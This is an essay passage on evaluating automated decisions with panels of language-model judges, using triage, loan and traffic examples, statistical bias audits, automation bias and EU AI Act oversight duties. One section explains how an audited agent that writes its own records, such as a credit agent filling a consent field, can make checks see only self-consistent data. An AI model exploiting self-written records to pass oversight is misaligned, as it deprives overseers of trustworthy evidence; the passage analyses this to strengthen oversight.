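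Reference judgements can also show whether the panel's scores fall within the range that most people give. Suppose 100 patients and nurses score each of the triage tool's decisions from 0 to 1, and 90 of them give the use of pharmacy records a score between 0.1 and 0.5. The panel's mean of 0.56 is then above nearly all of their scores, and it is too high whichever score in that range is right. The deontological judge's 0.1 is at the bottom of the range, and the consequentialist's 0.8 is far above it. The designer should first check whether the consequentialist's reasons account for what patients lose when a hospital reads their records without asking.

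## What a passed check does and does not show

Suppose the hospital's panel does well on every test so far, with its judges following their positions and its scores falling within the range that patients and nurses give. When the panel approves a decision, the hospital learns that these judges, reading this description under these settings, found no objection strong enough to block it. Better prompts or a better aggregation rule would make that finding more reliable, but it still would not cover anything the judges never see or have no authority to settle.

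### Patterns across decisions

A bank's software decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups. It approves 60 in group A and 40 in group B. A panel reviews the decisions one at a time and accepts all 200. In this invented example, the groups are equally qualified:

| Applicants in each group | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 strong | 40 | 40 |
| 20 borderline | 20 | 0 |
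| 40 weak | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in total | 60 | 40 |

A borderline applicant might have a steady job but a short credit history, so a careful lender could reasonably say yes or no. Every refusal in group B and every approval in group A is therefore defensible, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the two columns. A fair system that approved ten borderline applicants from each group would also get 200 acceptances, so no judge that sees one application at a time can tell the two systems apart. Adding the applicant's group to the case description would not help much, because the short credit history would still explain the refusal.

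A statistical audit can detect unequal treatment that the panel misses. If the software treated equally qualified groups alike, a gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time with samples of this size. With only 10 applicants in each group, the same gap (6 approvals against 4) would be weak evidence of unequal treatment.

Raw approval rates can mislead in both directions, though. If group A had 60 strong applicants and group B had 40, the software could approve 60 and 40 while applying the same standard to everyone. If group B instead had 60 strong applicants and 20 borderline ones, the software could refuse all 20 and still approve 60 people in each group, so the raw rates would hide the problem. The audit should compare applicants with similar qualifications, which in the table means 20 approvals out of 20 compared with none out of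 20. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, and that can be a moral question, for example if past discrimination explains why one group has shorter credit histories.

Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and EU law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now has an exception for finding and correcting bias. Under the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), a bank that uses high-risk software may process such data if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The bank must restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and not share it with other parties. The ban on sharing could prevent the bank from sending the data to another company's language model, so the bank may have to run the audit itself and give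 the panel only the totals. The exception does not require the bank to look for bias.

The bank can then submit the policy to the panel as well as the decisions. Almost any judge would object if told that the software approves every borderline applicant from one group and none from the other. The judges' positions matter more in harder cases. For example, a rule that refuses anyone who has moved house twice in a year might reduce defaults but also exclude many more people from one group than from the other. Zohny's ventilator debates come closest to this use, since the judges chose between allocation policies.

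Harm can also build up for one person. Someone who crosses the Bologna junction four times a day and waits an extra 12 seconds each time loses almost five hours a year. A judge that scores one light change at a time would evaluate only a 12-second delay, so the city should also audit the total delay for regular users of each crossing.

### Information from the system under evaluation

An audit's reliability depends on its records, and the software under evaluation often writes them. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives an example from the rules for a credit agent, software that handles loans. The agent must not mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer explicitly agreed. But the agent fills in the consent field, so a check that reads the field shows only that the agent's records are consistent with each other. If a case description repeats the entry, all five judges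 will read that the customer consented.

Rhodes would accept only fields that other infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write. For the credit agent, such a field might be a signature stored in a separate system. In the triage example, the pharmacy server's log would show which records the tool opened, whatever the tool reported. In Bologna, the signal hardware and road sensors could confirm when the light changed and who was waiting.

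Ordinary code can settle some questions without a judge if it has independent records. Rhodes describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A system that automated that decision would certify compliance that nobody had assessed.

Language models do not reliably distinguish questions that a fixed check can settle from those that need judgement. Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B classify 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules. All four classified 41 of them as suitable for a fixed check, but seven of those needed judgement. Rhodes suggests that such rules look mechanical because they include database field names. An automated test of the checks rejected five of the seven, but it accepted only 20 conditions,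 three of them wrongly. The sample is small, with only 24 conditions that needed judgement, and the models are old. But the errors all assigned a fixed check to a condition that needed judgement, which is the risky mistake, so a person should probably do the sorting when writing the rules.

The operator can also use independent logs to check whether the system submits all its decisions. If the signal hardware records 10,000 light changes and the panel receives 9,940 descriptions, someone should look for the other 60. The operator can then compare a random sample of descriptions with the logs to look for errors. If 2% of the descriptions contain an error, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

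Logs can also be incomplete, because a sensor that detects cars may miss a cyclist. A judge could request missing information, as the models did in experiments by Kilov and colleagues. But in a survey of 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues found only three that tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information, and only one that gave models a raw stream of information instead of a prepared case.

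### Who chooses the settings

Accurate records would not settle which positions belong on the panel. The triage panel gave the use of pharmacy records a mean score of 0.56 and accepted it. If the hospital replaced the care judge with a second judge concerned with patients' rights, and that judge also gave 0.1, the mean would fall to 0.46 and the panel would reject the decision, even though the facts and the other four scores were the same. Choosing the judges, their weights and the threshold is therefore a political choice as well as a moral one, because it determines in advance whose objections can stop a decision.

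No group is an obvious choice to make it. The engineers understand the tool, but their employer benefits when the panel approves the company's product. The hospital's managers answer for patient care, but they also want faster triage. Ethicists have no mandate from the patients, and their training may narrow the range of positions. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks in the evaluations they surveyed came from Western philosophy and psychology. The rare exceptions drew on Sanskrit moral tales or Chinese culture.

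Asking the patients would give the settings more legitimacy, but a majority vote could fail the people with the most to lose. Most patients may have nothing sensitive in their pharmacy records, while a few take medication for HIV or a psychiatric illness. A public authority could reasonably set limits that the hospital cannot trade away, such as a veto for certain rights violations. The hospital could then choose the remaining settings after consulting patients, with a separate meeting for the patients a mistake would hurt most.

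The strongest defence of a panel here is that every way of making such decisions gives some moral views more influence than others. A hospital ethics committee does this through its choice of members and through who speaks most persuasively, and nobody writes those weights down. A panel's operator can publish the weights and rerun old cases with different ones. Suppose a hospital that uses a panel reruns 1,000 past decisions with the weight of deontology raised from 20% to 40%, and 30 results change. Patients could then discuss those 30 cases, which is easier than debating whether the weight should be 20% or 40%.

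Publishing only the settings would not be enough. A patient who reads that deontology has a weight of 20% cannot tell whether the tool may open her pharmacy records. The published numbers also leave out the models' default leanings, which could change with the next software update. And a patient who objects to the weights needs a way to get them changed.

To contest a decision, the patient has to know that software was involved. Better Regulation's summary of Article 26 of the AI Act lists a duty to inform people when high-risk systems make or assist decisions that affect them. The patient would also need the case description, the verdicts and the reasons, and a person with the authority to correct the facts and reverse the decision. If her complaint is that the panel gives privacy too little weight, that person may be unable to help, so the hospital needs a separate procedure for reviewing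 the panel's settings.

Individuals can't easily contest a pattern of decisions. A refused applicant in group B sees one plausible letter from the bank and can't know about the other 199 decisions. Under the 2026 amendment, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it. Those documents may not include the panel's scores, so a bank that wants outsiders to be able to check its panel should keep the scores and offer to share them.

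### Relying on machine moral judgement

Even if everyone accepted the settings, it would still be unclear how far to rely on a moral verdict from software that may not understand it. Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that understanding is unnecessary if a system's behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. This includes responding to the relevant facts, accepting correction and giving reasons that people find satisfactory. Brophy proposes ten criteria for assessing this and illustrates them with a hypothetical self-driving public bus.

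The argument has some appeal. People rightly leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though the alarm doesn't understand fire. We also often rely on people whose motives we can't fully see, so opacity is a poor reason to reject only machines.

The main objection is that many philosophers hold that moral justification requires someone to understand the reasons and act on them, so a correct output with a suitable explanation is not enough. Brophy thinks language models probably lack this understanding, and notes that their explanations may come after the answer and misdescribe how they reached it. He replies by treating justification as a public performance, which people assess by whether the stated reason is intelligible and morally sound.

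A panel's objections are usually much easier to check than its approvals. If a judge objects that patients never consented, a person can check the claim and decide whether it matters without knowing how the judge works internally. The value of an approval depends on how reliably the panel notices problems, and nobody has published good evidence of that for panels whose judges are assigned positions.

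Brophy does not examine who is responsible, saying only that responsibility probably lies collectively with designers, companies or regulators. Collective responsibility can leave each party blaming another. The company that built the triage tool can blame the panel for approving its decision, the company that trained the models can blame the prompts, and the hospital can say that it followed the recommended settings. The hospital can reduce this problem by deciding before it uses the panel who is responsible for the case descriptions, who is responsible for the settings and who can stop the tool.

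A patient who asks why the hospital read her records should also get a reason someone at the hospital is prepared to defend. "Four of the five models approved" only describes a procedure. A doctor may use an argument from one of the models, provided the doctor has examined it and agrees with it.

### Whether reviewers defer to the panel

Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person approves whatever the software recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and researchers have documented it in aviation for decades. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that volunteers in a simulated flight task did worse with a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments contradicted them.

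Reviewing an ethical verdict differs from monitoring instruments. A reviewer may feel more confident disagreeing about privacy than about an engine reading, or may be more easily swayed because there is no instrument to check. No published experiment appears to have measured how much people defer to a panel of language models on ethical questions.

Suppose the panel approves 20% of objectionable decisions, and a reviewer working alone would miss 30% of the ones the panel approved.

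| How the reviewer treats the panel's approvals | Objectionable decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| Examines all of them | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |
| Accepts half without examining them | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 13% |
| Accepts all of them | 20% |

An operator who relied on the first row could have more than three times as many bad decisions as expected. The operator can't tell which row applies from how often a reviewer overrules the panel, because a low number could mean that the panel is good or that the reviewer is not looking. A better test is to mix in cases where the operator already knows the panel's verdict is wrong. If the reviewer overrules the panel in only 10 of 50 such cases, the review adds much less than it seems to. Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the panel's might also help, though it takes more time.

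### What EU law requires

Under the AI Act, both deference and responsibility are legal matters when a system is high-risk. The Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop a system, from *deployers*, which use it. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes assessing creditworthiness and emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

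The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment signed in July 2026 postponed them. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's law database, lists the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
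| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

According to the amendment's preamble, the postponement was due to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Civil-society groups objected. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) says the postponement delays much-needed protection and warns that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date.

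Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

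A panel's approval therefore cannot count as human oversight, even if its judges are more accurate than the people they would replace. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an automated traffic controller could act within seconds while people monitor it and can shut it down. For some biometric identification, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

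A panel could help overseers by pointing out unusual decisions, but it would also give them another automated output to over-rely on. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in the provider's manual will do little to reduce over-reliance when a reviewer has hundreds of flagged cases and five minutes for each.

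Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III systems, so a public hospital with an emergency triage tool would need an assessment. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, which would include the bank in the loan example.

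The duty probably would not apply to the Bologna traffic system. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the duty excludes safety components in road traffic, although the oversight rules still apply to them. The 2026 amendment adds that software used only for purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A faulty traffic light can injure people, so the label "performance optimized" in the Bologna record would not settle whether the system is a safety component.

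Here is what a panel could contribute to each part of the assessment:

| Required content | Possible contribution from a panel |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system in its own processes | Little, since the judges do not know those processes |
| How long and how often the deployer will use it | None |
| Which groups of people it is likely to affect | Suggestions of groups that staff have overlooked |
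| Which specific harms those groups risk | Objections that the judges raised in trial cases |
| How human oversight will work | Rules for when the panel escalates a decision, but not the people who respond |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Draft measures that the deployer would have to adopt and carry out |

Verdicts on single decisions would leave most of this table empty, even if they were all approvals. The deployer must also notify the supervising authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. The amendment reduces the paperwork by letting deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office must also prepare a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, but the deployer remains responsible for the assessment.

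Adding a panel could even create more work for the bank under the Act. If the bank's software waits for the panel's verdict before it grants or refuses a loan, the panel may count as part of the high-risk system. The bank would then need people who understand the panel's limits and can overrule it, and an assessment of the harm the panel itself might do, such as rejecting loans because its models are biased.
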